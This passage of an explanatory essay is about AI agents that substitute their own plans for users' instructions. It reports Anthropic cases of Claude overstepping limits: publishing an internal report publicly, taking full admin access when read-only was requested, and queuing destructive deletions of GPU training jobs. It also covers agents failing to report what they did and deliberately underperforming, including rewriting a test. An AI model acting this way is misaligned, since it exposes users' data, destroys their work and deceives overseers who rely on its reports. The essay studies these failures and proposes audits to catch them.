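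Programmers have a form of disclosure that doesn't depend on the agent. Most use version control, software that records changes to files and can restore earlier versions. Like Google's correction notice, it shows what changed and lets the user undo it, but the programmer has to look through the changes to find the one that matters.

### Agents that substitute their own plan

Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which auto mode blocked Claude from going beyond what someone had asked for:

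- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- Someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and lined up deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

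The failed upload most resembles sending a confidential draft to CNN instead of CCN. Claude kept the general goal of sharing the report but dropped the most important detail, who could read it. The billing case is similar, because full control includes the ability to read bills. An agent can satisfy the goal it inferred and still ignore a limit the user set on purpose.

Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude would have mentioned these changes of plan if nothing had blocked them, so the cases are evidence that it substituted its own plan, but not that it did so silently. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence of silence, because most of the agents that acted despite signs of a second matching record often didn't mention it. Neither source shows how often agents silently replace users' instructions in everyday work. A company could find out by comparing the request, the agent's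 recorded actions and its final report for a random sample of tasks.

Such a comparison would also turn up deliberate underperformance, in which a model understands the task, does it badly on purpose, and reports that it has finished. A model that misjudged what the user wanted may give the same misleading report, but the remedy is different. If an agent rewrote the discount test because it misjudged what the programmer wanted, telling it that the $100 rule is intentional should solve the problem. That explanation wouldn't help if the agent was underperforming on purpose, because it already knew what the programmer wanted.
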